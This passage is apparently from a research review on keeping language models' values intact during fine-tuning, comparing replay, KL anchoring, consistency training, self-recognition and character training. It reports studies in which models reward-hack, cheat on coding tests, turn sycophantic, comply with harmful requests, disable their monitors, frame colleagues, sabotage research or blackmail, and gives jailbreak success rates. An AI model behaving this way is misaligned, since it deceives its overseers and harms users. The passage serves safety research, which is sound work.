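Other features of GRPO seem to matter less. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less but also forgot little.

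The model also has to regenerate the text as it trains. When Llama-3.2-1B learned the general-knowledge task from its own correct answers, all written before training, it lost 34.6 points elsewhere, compared with 28.9 points when it learned from the larger model's answers. In Qwen models, generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. This fits the gradient argument for replay, because text the model wrote before training is no longer typical of it once its weights have changed. Yang and colleagues' success with answers written only once is harder to explain, though their use of LoRA may have limited the damage.

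None of this shows that on-policy training preserves values. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among the other tasks but reported only the average across all the tasks. Seawell and colleagues' compassion-trained model lost half its score under GRPO on coding prompts. Training a model on its own attempts may prevent incidental damage, but it can't stop a reward from favouring answers that don't mention the animals.

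*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests this more directly, using models trained on data with an inoculation prompt. When that prompt appeared word for word at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own text, and about 22% if it had trained on text from a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not.

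### Consistently bad behaviour

Consistency training could make bad behaviour consistent too. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. Some exploited flaws in how tasks were scored (reward hacking), some showed emergent misalignment, some relied on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, and some confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. The last two columns give the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points.

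| Misbehaviour | Runs that reduced it | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading cues | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The objection is therefore right about sycophancy but mostly wrong about reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

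Consistency may not fully explain the benefits or the increase in sycophancy, however. Training the models on one of their own answers per prompt, with no selection or comparison, also tended to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and didn't increase sycophancy. Choosing among answers with an outside reward model did increase sycophancy, so the increase may come from selecting answers rather than from self-agreement.

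A less expected result was that the models became slightly more compliant with harmful requests after consistency training. Their average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Starting from a model that can be trusted

Defenders of consistency training reply that it should start from good behaviour. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts whose clean versions the model handled safely. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave bad answers even to clean prompts, which made those answers poor training targets. Their results also varied with the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base Llama models but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

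The teacher can also be given a context that brings out its best behaviour. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for contexts that activate a model's safety reasoning, then trained the model to behave the same way without those contexts. This balanced safety and reasoning better than learning from another model or from the model's own pre-written answers.

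A model that starts out safe can still become less safe through self-distillation, though. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, began with models that responded safely to all 20 of the harmful prompts used for training. The teacher received the same prompts with a harmless cue added, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After each update, the new model became the next teacher. When Qwen3-14B trained on text written by the teacher with the cue "Excellent", its compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%. Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. On-policy training with the same cue raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57%. Praise from a simulated user for refusing also made Qwen3 less safe.

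These figures come from the most misaligned usable checkpoint of each run, so they show how bad the drift can get, not what is typical. Harmless prompts caused the drift when they were selected for that purpose, but not when they were chosen at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply and each round amplifies the shift.

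If that is right, a frozen teacher should largely prevent the problem. The student could then learn only to respond to the cue as the original model does, and neither harmless cue made the original model more compliant. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results on the new task, while using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable. They chose a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. That teacher still drifts, though more slowly, and they did not test whether the model's refusals drift with it.

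## Strengthening the model's sense of its own identity

A self-consistency task rewards a model for giving matching answers, whatever they are, while an identity-reinforcing task trains it to give answers that match the character it plays.

The case for such tasks rests on the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, refusing to help with a bomb, admitting a mistake and considering the horses' welfare before recommending a cull may all be traits of that character. Replay and KL anchoring need prompts that cover each trait, but training that ties the model more firmly to the character might protect all of them at once, including ones nobody thought to list.

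Two findings suggest that good behaviour is linked to the assistant identity. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a story in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, but still did so fairly often. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after training on bad examples. The training weakened internal features linked to the assistant identity and strengthened others linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation.

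Neither finding shows that strengthening the identity would protect anything.

### Recognising its own writing

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, ran the most direct test so far, on GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance. They showed each model a news article with two summaries, one written by the model itself and one by Claude 2.1, and asked which summary it had written. The right answer is a single digit. With 2,000 such pairs, training minimises

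$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(k \mid a, s_1, s_2)\right]$$

where a is the article, s₁ and s₂ are the summaries, and k is 1 or 2 depending on which summary is the model's own.

The task has no moral content, so any effect on values must be indirect. The "own" summaries always came from the version of the model about to be trained. A model already damaged by bad data therefore learned to recognise its current writing and was not trained on text from the undamaged original.

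Tagade and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with four datasets: unpopular aesthetic tastes, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and insecure code. They trained GPT-4.1 on only the aesthetic tastes and the insecure code, and the two open models on everything except the code. To provide a comparison with self-recognition training, they trained other copies on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions or counting the words in a summary.

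They scored misalignment in four ways. Two were the error rate on TruthfulQA and the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. The other two were agentic scenarios, one testing whether the model would try to disable the system that monitors it, and the other whether it would frame a colleague to gain more control of company resources. The model had no real tools in these scenarios, so the results show only what it was willing to do. The main score is a plain average of the four, from 0 to 1. Because TruthfulQA partly tests knowledge, the average also reflects ability.

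Bad training damaged the models' identities as well as their behaviour. When asked "Who are you?" 100 times, the original models gave one or two kinds of answer. Most of the badly trained models gave many more, and often failed to name themselves or their developer. In all but one case (Seed-OSS trained on unpopular tastes), the badly trained models' accuracy at picking out their own summaries also fell to about 50%, which is chance. None of the training data was about authorship. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes similar damage to a model's general ability to keep characters distinct and coherent.

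### Self-recognition as a cure

Self-recognition training reduces misalignment, but so does training on other kinds of data. Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes raised its average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49. A second round of training lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, whether the data was self-recognition, financial advice, medical advice or general knowledge. Self-recognition training left the highest error on TruthfulQA, at 0.25 compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others.

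The results on the open models give even less reason to prefer self-recognition. On Qwen, it was the weakest of the four treatments, and correct advice was the strongest. On Seed-OSS, it beat general knowledge on all three bad datasets, but correct advice again did best overall.

A side experiment with word counting may explain why such different treatments all work. Training Qwen on unpopular tastes had made it much worse at counting words, risky financial advice had made it slightly worse, and bad medical advice had made it better. Training it to count words then reduced misalignment in the first two cases and had no effect in the third. Tagade and colleagues take this as partial evidence that the treatments work by restoring abilities that the earlier training had damaged. But there are only three cases, and the financial one fits poorly because misalignment fell a good deal even though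 counting had hardly suffered. The researchers suggest that practice at counting also restored other abilities.

### Self-recognition as prevention

Training on the same data before the harmful training produced clearer differences. On GPT-4.1, all four kinds of data reduced average misalignment, but only self-recognition data improved all four measures. Correct financial or medical advice made the model less likely to interfere with its monitor but worse on TruthfulQA, and general-knowledge data had the opposite effects.

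Self-recognition also gave the lowest average on Qwen for unpopular tastes and risky financial advice. In the financial case, correct advice surprisingly left Qwen more misaligned than no preparation did. On Seed-OSS, self-recognition worked best against unpopular tastes and bad medical advice, while correct medical advice worked best against risky financial advice.

So self-recognition was the only preparation that never made matters substantially worse, though it was not always the best. This is useful to a developer who can't predict what customers will upload. The developer can also apply it before releasing the model and, unlike with most auxiliary objectives, needs no control over the later training.

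The advantage is small, though, and Tagade and colleagues call it mild. All the later training in these tests used deliberately bad data, and none of the four measures counts refusals. The results therefore don't show whether self-recognition would have prevented the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues saw after training on harmless instructions.

### Mixing in self-descriptions

To protect the model during the bad training itself, Tagade and colleagues used a different kind of data. They had the model answer questions about its own nature from an existing dataset on AI consciousness, then mixed its answers into the unpopular-tastes data at shares from 1% to 33%. They compared this with mixing in ordinary benign instructions, and with inoculation prompting that used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant."

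Self-descriptions reduced GPT-4.1's average misalignment more than either alternative. This is the best result for an identity-reinforcing task used as an auxiliary objective in the strict sense, but the main comparison covers only one model and one dataset. The amount of training data also differs, since inoculation prompting adds no examples, while making self-descriptions one-third of the data increases the number of examples by 50%.

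The comparison does not show whether the subject of the added text matters. Self-descriptions differ from ordinary instructions in subject, but they may also differ in who wrote them. Training a model on its own writing (on-policy data) causes less forgetting in other settings, so a useful control would be the same amount of GPT-4.1's writing on topics unrelated to itself.

Self-descriptions and inoculation prompting improved largely different measures, and using both worked better than using either alone. The combination also reduced the misalignment that system prompts similar to the inoculation prompt can bring back. With both methods, the model still picked up some unpopular tastes, but fewer as the share of self-descriptions rose.

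Training on self-descriptions can do harm if the model that wrote them was already damaged. Tagade and colleagues collected self-descriptions from a GPT-4.1 that had been through the unpopular-tastes training and used them to train a fresh copy. The copy became slightly more misaligned on average than the model that wrote them, mainly in the agentic scenarios. Self-descriptions from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. A developer using this method should therefore generate the self-descriptions before any damage occurs.

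Timing also seems to matter. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious while still calling itself an AI. Doing this before training on bad financial, medical or sports advice hardly changed the share of harmful answers, and the model rated itself as more misaligned. Doing it afterwards reduced both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment. But examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers about as much, so the claim of consciousness can't explain the improvement. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both sets may reinforce the standard assistant character, because in both the model talks about itself as an AI. Examples that claimed self-awareness did not have the same effect, which somewhat weakens that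 explanation.

### Randomised authorship labels

If a damaged identity helps to cause misalignment, then damaging it on purpose should make misalignment worse. Tagade and colleagues tested this by reusing the summary pairs with labels chosen at random. The loss is then lowest when the model gives each position a probability of one half, at

$$-\ln\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

so training pushes the model towards guessing. They call this identity-confusion finetuning.

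In Qwen and Seed-OSS, adding identity-confusion training before or after the bad data caused more misalignment than the bad data alone. There are no figures for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's safety checks rejected every model that had both kinds of training. Tagade and colleagues count the rejections as further evidence of severe misalignment. That is plausible, but the rejections don't show how the models would have behaved or which part of their training caused the problem.

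This is the strongest evidence that identity has a causal role, since only the labels differed from the helpful version, while the articles, summaries and question stayed the same. However, training on random labels also teaches a model that its answers needn't follow from the text in front of it, which might do harm on any subject. Testing random labels on an unrelated question, such as which summary mentions more people, would show how much of the effect comes from confusion about identity, but Tagade and colleagues do not report such a test.

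### When the identity survives bad training

Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code affected it differently from training it on unpopular tastes. The model still named itself correctly and consistently when asked who it was, although it gave disturbed answers when asked to reply as a Python string. Tagade and colleagues predicted that identity-based treatments would help less here because there was less damage to repair, and the treatments did help less.

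The prediction came true, but that result depends on how identity is measured. GPT-4.1's ability to recognise its own summaries fell to about chance after training on insecure code too, so by that measure its identity was badly damaged and the treatments should have worked well. The comparison also involves only two datasets, which differ in many other ways.

Weckauff and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-32B. They asked each badly trained model 150 times whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They also asked it 350 sensitive questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

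| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The last three models behaved badly while describing themselves as good. The insecure-code model could pick out its own answer from a pair 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but 14% of the time when it was very harmful. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were also nearly at right angles, so training could change one without the other.

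This is a serious problem for the idea that a model's values follow from its view of its own character. If a model can still describe itself as good while giving harmful legal advice, then reinforcing that description may not make the advice less harmful. The objection applies less to self-recognition training than to training on self-descriptions, because self-recognition training never has the model say that it is good.

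### Removing the identity prompt

The result hardest to reconcile with the theory involves Qwen2.5's default system prompt. The model's software adds this prompt, which begins "You are Qwen", to any training example without a system prompt. When Tagade and colleagues removed it during the bad training, the model became less misaligned on all three datasets. For risky financial advice, misalignment fell by more than half.

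Tagade and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment needs a coherent character to destabilise. On this view, a developer who creates a well-defined assistant also makes it vulnerable to bad data, so reminding the model of its identity during training may not be enough to protect it. They conclude that developers should train a model to keep its identity as well as telling it what that identity is.

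This saves the theory but makes it hard to test, because identity can now either protect the model or expose it, so almost any result would fit. In a narrower, more plausible version, whether identity protects the model depends on the behaviour that training links to it, so mentioning the identity isn't enough. The prompt links the name Qwen to whatever the model is learning, which here was to give bad advice. The summary task links the identity only to the ability to recognise its own writing.

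Another possible explanation, which doesn't require damage to the identity, is that Qwen2.5 normally runs with its identity prompt, so training without the prompt takes place in an unusual context and less of what the model learns may carry over to normal use. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models under different system prompts, teaching them habits such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their state under its default prompt. The further the prompt moved them, the more the new habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Testing the Qwen2.5 models without the identity prompt would help separate the two explanations, since bad behaviour tied to the unusual context should reappear when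 the prompt is absent.

Zhao and colleagues also used their account to design an objective called persona-preserving regularisation. It trains the model on the task under one system prompt and adds a KL penalty that limits changes to its outputs under the default prompt. They taught two models to cheat on coding tests under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", then measured cheating under that prompt and others.

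| Model and method | Cheating, training prompt (%) | Cheating, other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no protection | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, KL penalty | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, replay of default answers | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no protection | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL penalty | 86.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay of default answers | 86.7 | 25.0 |

The objective kept most of the cheating inside the context where the model had learned it, but did not reduce it there. It is a form of KL anchoring or replay with a well-chosen context, and it protects the default character by keeping that character's answers stable, without training self-knowledge. That makes it the easiest of these methods to explain, and the explanation requires no claim about how the model sees itself.

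### Open Character Training

Another approach is to build a richer character from the start. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and devoted to human flourishing, as well as one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Each character began as a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

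In the first stage, a larger model answered a set of prompts while playing the character, and the smaller model answered the same prompts normally. Direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, then moved the smaller model towards the in-character answers.

The second stage reinforces the model's identity. The partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, 1,000 for each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a long encyclopaedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. It also produced 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 texts. They wanted the model to fill in details that the original list had left out and then learn them.

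To test how firmly the character held, they took conversations in which the original, untrained model had given the first reply, and had the trained model respond to "Tell me more." That first reply, written in the ordinary assistant's style, pushed the trained model toward the same style. They then used a separate classifier to predict the intended character from the second reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

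| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection clearly made the characters more stable. Some of the gain may come from further training on in-character text, since the first-stage models did not get 12,000 extra examples of another kind for comparison. The classifier also responds to manner, which is much of what changed. For example, when asked where to buy steroids, Llama declined in every character that Maiya and colleagues illustrate, sometimes gently and sometimes with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger.

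A pleasant character doesn't guarantee better answers either. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one, although Gemma's rose slightly with both. The method can strengthen a bad character as readily as a good one, and the 11 characters included a malicious assistant.

More importantly for preserving values, the model's weights stayed fixed in this test while it resisted the influence of an earlier reply in the conversation. Maiya and colleagues did not then fine-tune their models on mathematics or customer data, so the scores do not measure whether an introspective model would keep its character through later training.

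### Characters under later training

Kutasov and colleagues come closer to such a test. They trained a model on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of Claude's values and character, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large enough set of these texts reduced the rate at which the model blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round was aimed at harmlessness, so it put little pressure on the model's values. The model also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The researchers take this gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the character.

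Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, did use unrelated later training. They built a character into the model from the start of pretraining by inserting short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the documents, then used post-training to link that character to the assistant. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters. After post-training, the researchers trained them on 60,000 chemistry lessons.

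Training on chemistry lowered every model's scores for following its constitution and for avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas. The models trained on the character from the start of pretraining still scored highest on both, but they had also started highest, so this doesn't establish that their values declined more slowly. The scores are also a little uncertain, because after the chemistry training the models could no longer answer with a single letter, and the researchers had to supply the opening words of each answer.

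Giving models the character during pretraining did not clearly protect their refusals. After the chemistry training, plain harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. If refusals and moral choices were traits of a single character, a model that kept its lead in moral choices should also have kept some advantage in refusals. Replaying 3,000 safety examples during the chemistry training, one for every 20 lessons, brought the success rate back to about 2% in every model and reversed most of the decline in values, including in models that had never been given the character during pretraining.

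## Which objectives protect values without blocking learning

A frozen model keeps all its values but learns nothing. Most auxiliary objectives can come close to that result if their coefficient is high enough, so a low rate of misalignment after training is weak evidence for an objective unless the model also learned its task. Three studies have compared several objectives on both value preservation and task learning, with conflicting results. Kaczér and colleagues recommend replay over KL anchoring. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found that KL anchoring worked better than replay. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test replay, and their results for KL anchoring are weaker than their abstract suggests.

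### What protection has to cost

The cost of protection depends on how far the new task relies on the same weights as the old behaviour. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, make this precise. They take a set of reference prompts on which the model's outputs should stay the same, and allow a fixed budget ρ of KL divergence on them. Let g be the gradient of the task loss, F the Fisher information matrix on the reference prompts and Δθ the change in the weights. The best small update then solves

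$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho, \quad \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

The limit ε keeps the step small enough for the quadratic approximation of KL divergence to hold. When both limits bind, the solution is

$$\Delta\theta^{*} \;\propto\; -(F+\alpha I)^{-1} g$$

where α grows as the budget gets looser. With an unlimited budget, this is an ordinary gradient step.

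If α is 1, the update keeps all its movement in a direction that doesn't affect the reference outputs, where F has an eigenvalue of 0. In a direction with an eigenvalue of 9, it keeps only 1/(9 + 1), or a tenth. Protection therefore barely limits learning if the task mostly needs directions that leave the reference outputs alone, but limits it severely if the task mostly needs directions that change them. Jung and colleagues use "entanglement" for the overlap between the directions a task needs and those that change the reference outputs. A good objective avoids limiting learning unnecessarily, but no objective can teach a heavily entangled task while barely changing those outputs.

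The budget also sets an easily interpreted limit on harm. If the KL divergence on the reference prompts is D, the probability of any chosen class of bad outputs rises by at most √(D/2) on average. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a rise of at most 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing a rise of at most one point requires a divergence of no more than 0.0002 nats. Like KL anchoring, this guarantee depends on the choice of prompts, because it covers only the kinds of prompt in the reference set.

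### Four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They held out a tenth of the 6,000 examples in each dataset. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, in three formats, to see how far misalignment had spread. They also asked held-out questions on the training topic, where a high rate of bad answers counts as success because it shows that the model learned what the data taught.

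They compared KL anchoring on the training text, LDIFS, preventive steering with an evil vector, inoculation prompting and several versions of replay. The replayed examples came from a public set of harmless requests, mostly with helpful answers instead of the usual refusals. To find the most useful examples, the researchers scored each request x and answer y by

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}(y\mid x;\,\theta^{\text{mis}}_k) \;-\; \mathcal{L}(y\mid x;\,\theta^{\text{aligned}})$$

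where 𝓛 is the loss on the answer. The K misaligned models were three copies that had already learned to give bad legal, medical or security advice. An answer scores highly if the aligned model finds it natural and the misaligned models find it surprising. The loss on such an example rises sharply as soon as training starts to make the model misaligned, which is when replay needs to push back.

The table gives percentages of answers, averaged over the four datasets. Replayed examples amount to 5% of the training data in every case.

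| Protection | General questions: misaligned (7B) | General questions: incoherent (7B) | Training topic: misaligned (7B) | General questions: misaligned (32B) | Training topic: misaligned (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL anchoring | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
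| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Replay, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Replay, selected | 2.3 | 17.0 | 36.4 | 11.3 | 41.5 |
| Replay, selected, no refusals | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |
| Replay, self-written answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 42.9 |

In the 7B model, selected replay without refusals cut general misalignment by 94.3% on average, and preventive steering cut it by 96.6%. By the same calculation, KL anchoring cut it by about 91.5% and LDIFS by about 2%. The differences among the three successful methods mean little because nearly every score comes from a single run. For example, two runs of KL anchoring on the legal data with the same penalty weight had scores of 2.2% and 3.0%.

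The methods differed much more in how well the model learned the training topic. The 7B model learned it fully with replay, but only about half as much with KL anchoring. Steering's effect depended on the data. The steered model learned to write insecure code about as readily as an unprotected model (51.3% against 51.6%), but it gave bad legal advice only 3.9% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the unprotected model.

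Whether this counts against KL anchoring and steering depends on what the provider wants. Here, bad medical advice stands in for any new behaviour a customer might legitimately ask for. But a provider worried about malicious customers would rather the model didn't learn to give the advice at all. Replay doesn't help that provider, because the model behaves well on general questions but still gives as much bad medical advice as it would without replay.

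### What the choice of settings hides

Kaczér and colleagues used one setting per method for the main comparison, but their tuning runs show that how much learning a method blocks depends heavily on the data. With a penalty weight of 0.03 instead of 0.1, KL anchoring reduced general misalignment after training on insecure code from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the model still learned almost all of the task. After training on bad legal advice, the same weight left general misalignment at 18.4%. Raising it to 0.1 brought that rate down to 2% or 3%, but the model also learned less of the task, with bad legal advice falling from 22.7% to about 9%. In Jung and colleagues' terms, bad legal advice seems far more entangled with the model's general behaviour than insecure code is.

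Preventive steering also looks better on some data at a lower strength than the 5 used in the main comparison. At 1.5, the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 1.5% of general questions and still learned nearly all of the bad advice (49.5%, compared with 51.7% without steering). Similarly, with Tang and colleagues' hallucination vector, most of the fall in attack success had happened by a strength of 1.25, when the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. General knowledge also held up, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 points across strengths for each model and trait.

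LDIFS had no good setting among the five weights that Kaczér and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 1.0.

Replay was less effective in the larger model. With a 5% share of replayed data, carefully selected examples did little better than random ones, and selection without the refusal filter did much worse, leaving 11.3% of general answers misaligned. Filtering out refusals by keyword lowered this to 4.5%. A model probably learns little from refusals about answering innocent questions well, which is another reason not to expect replaying refusals to protect other values. Raising the share of replayed data to 20% reduced general misalignment to 1.6% with random examples and 0.8% with selected ones.

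### Harmless tasks

An objective that prevents a model from learning to give bad advice might still let it learn useful things. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with three harmless tasks. The first is the algebra with swapped symbols, where 4 + 2 is 8 if "+" means multiplication, and the second is the questions in Faroese. The third is a small reinforcement-learning test in which Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the range across three versions of the algebra task.

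| Protection | Exchanged symbols | Faroese | Mathematics with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0–1 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| None | 30–38 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL anchoring | 0–1 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 29–38 | 39.5 | – |
| Preventive steering | 32–39 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 34–38 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Replay, random | 29–38 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Replay, selected, no refusals | 33–38 | 40.3 | – |

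With the KL penalty, accuracy on the exchanged symbols was exactly what it had been before training. The penalty did not prevent learning in general, since with the ordinary symbols the penalised model reached 48.2%, compared with 37.0% for the unprotected one. The penalised model also learned to answer Faroese questions, which suggests that the penalty doesn't block learning just because the material is unfamiliar. Those questions require picking out part of a passage, which the reference model can already do in other languages. But the reference model gives almost no probability to "8" after "4 + 2 =", the correct answer under the exchanged symbols, and a KL penalty measured from the tuned model to the reference model is heaviest on outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

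The result may also depend on the penalty weight. Kaczér and colleagues report only a weight of 0.1 for this task, and a lighter penalty might have let the model learn the new symbols, as it did with insecure code. Most customers want something closer to the Faroese task than to redefined arithmetic, so this failure is a reason for caution with unusual tasks, not a general argument against KL anchoring.

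Steering the model towards evil improved its Faroese. Over five runs, it averaged 48.9% with steering and 40.7% without. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that steering may prevent overfitting. In reinforcement learning, steering at the same strength failed badly, and even at a strength of 1 the model learned nothing, finishing at 66.0%. This is probably because supervised training supplies the right answers whatever state the model is in, while under GRPO the steered model has to find them itself.

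In the GRPO test, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 lowered the score by only three points, but with a weight of 1.0 the model finished at 61.3%, below its starting score. Replay did not lower the score, even when a fifth of the data was replayed. These figures are averages over three runs, but the tests used only 100 problems. The tests also did not measure misalignment, so they show how much each method hinders reinforcement learning but not whether it protects the model's values.

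### When a KL penalty beat replay

Azarbal and colleagues deliberately made protection difficult by testing seven methods with only a small set of aligned examples, which did not cover all the situations in which the model might misbehave. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep its other behaviour intact.

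Mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the task. The two best combinations of alignment and learning came from a KL penalty on the same examples and from direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods. Azarbal and colleagues also cite independent work on the same medical dataset in which a KL penalty beat mixing.

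Their second experiment is closer to a mistake a real developer might make by accident. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. To prevent this, the researchers used examples in which the assistant corrects false claims about capital cities.

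KL anchoring and a penalty on changed activations both looked promising in this setting, but gradient projection gave the best result. Like A-GEM, it removes the part of the task update that conflicts with the aligned examples. Results varied widely over six runs, however, so the ranking is uncertain. The model also stopped confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when the corrections covered that topic, not when they covered capitals.

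Azarbal and colleagues showed the same limitation more clearly in a toy experiment. They taught a model to assign colours to points on a plane by a rule that depended on an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours for words such as "happy", and the model lost the original rule for every other kind of word. Adding training points for one word from another category, such as "pizza", restored the rule for that word but barely helped with other foods. With five words from a category, the improvement began to spread to the rest of the category. Negative emotions were the hardest category to recover, presumably because words like "sad" are so close to the reversed ones. If the same is true of values, the ones closest to the new task will be the hardest to protect.

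### Six objectives on harmless data

Both of those studies used data with an obvious flaw, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues used ordinary questions on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They kept everything except the objective as similar as possible. They compared plain supervised fine-tuning with inoculation prompting, DPO and a KL penalty on the task's own prompts. They also tested conditional fine-tuning, which puts a "safe" or "unsafe" marker before each prompt, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer.

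The table shows the average success rate, in percent, of five jailbreaks against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 95% confidence intervals extend 1.0 to 1.9 points on either side of each average.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
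| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
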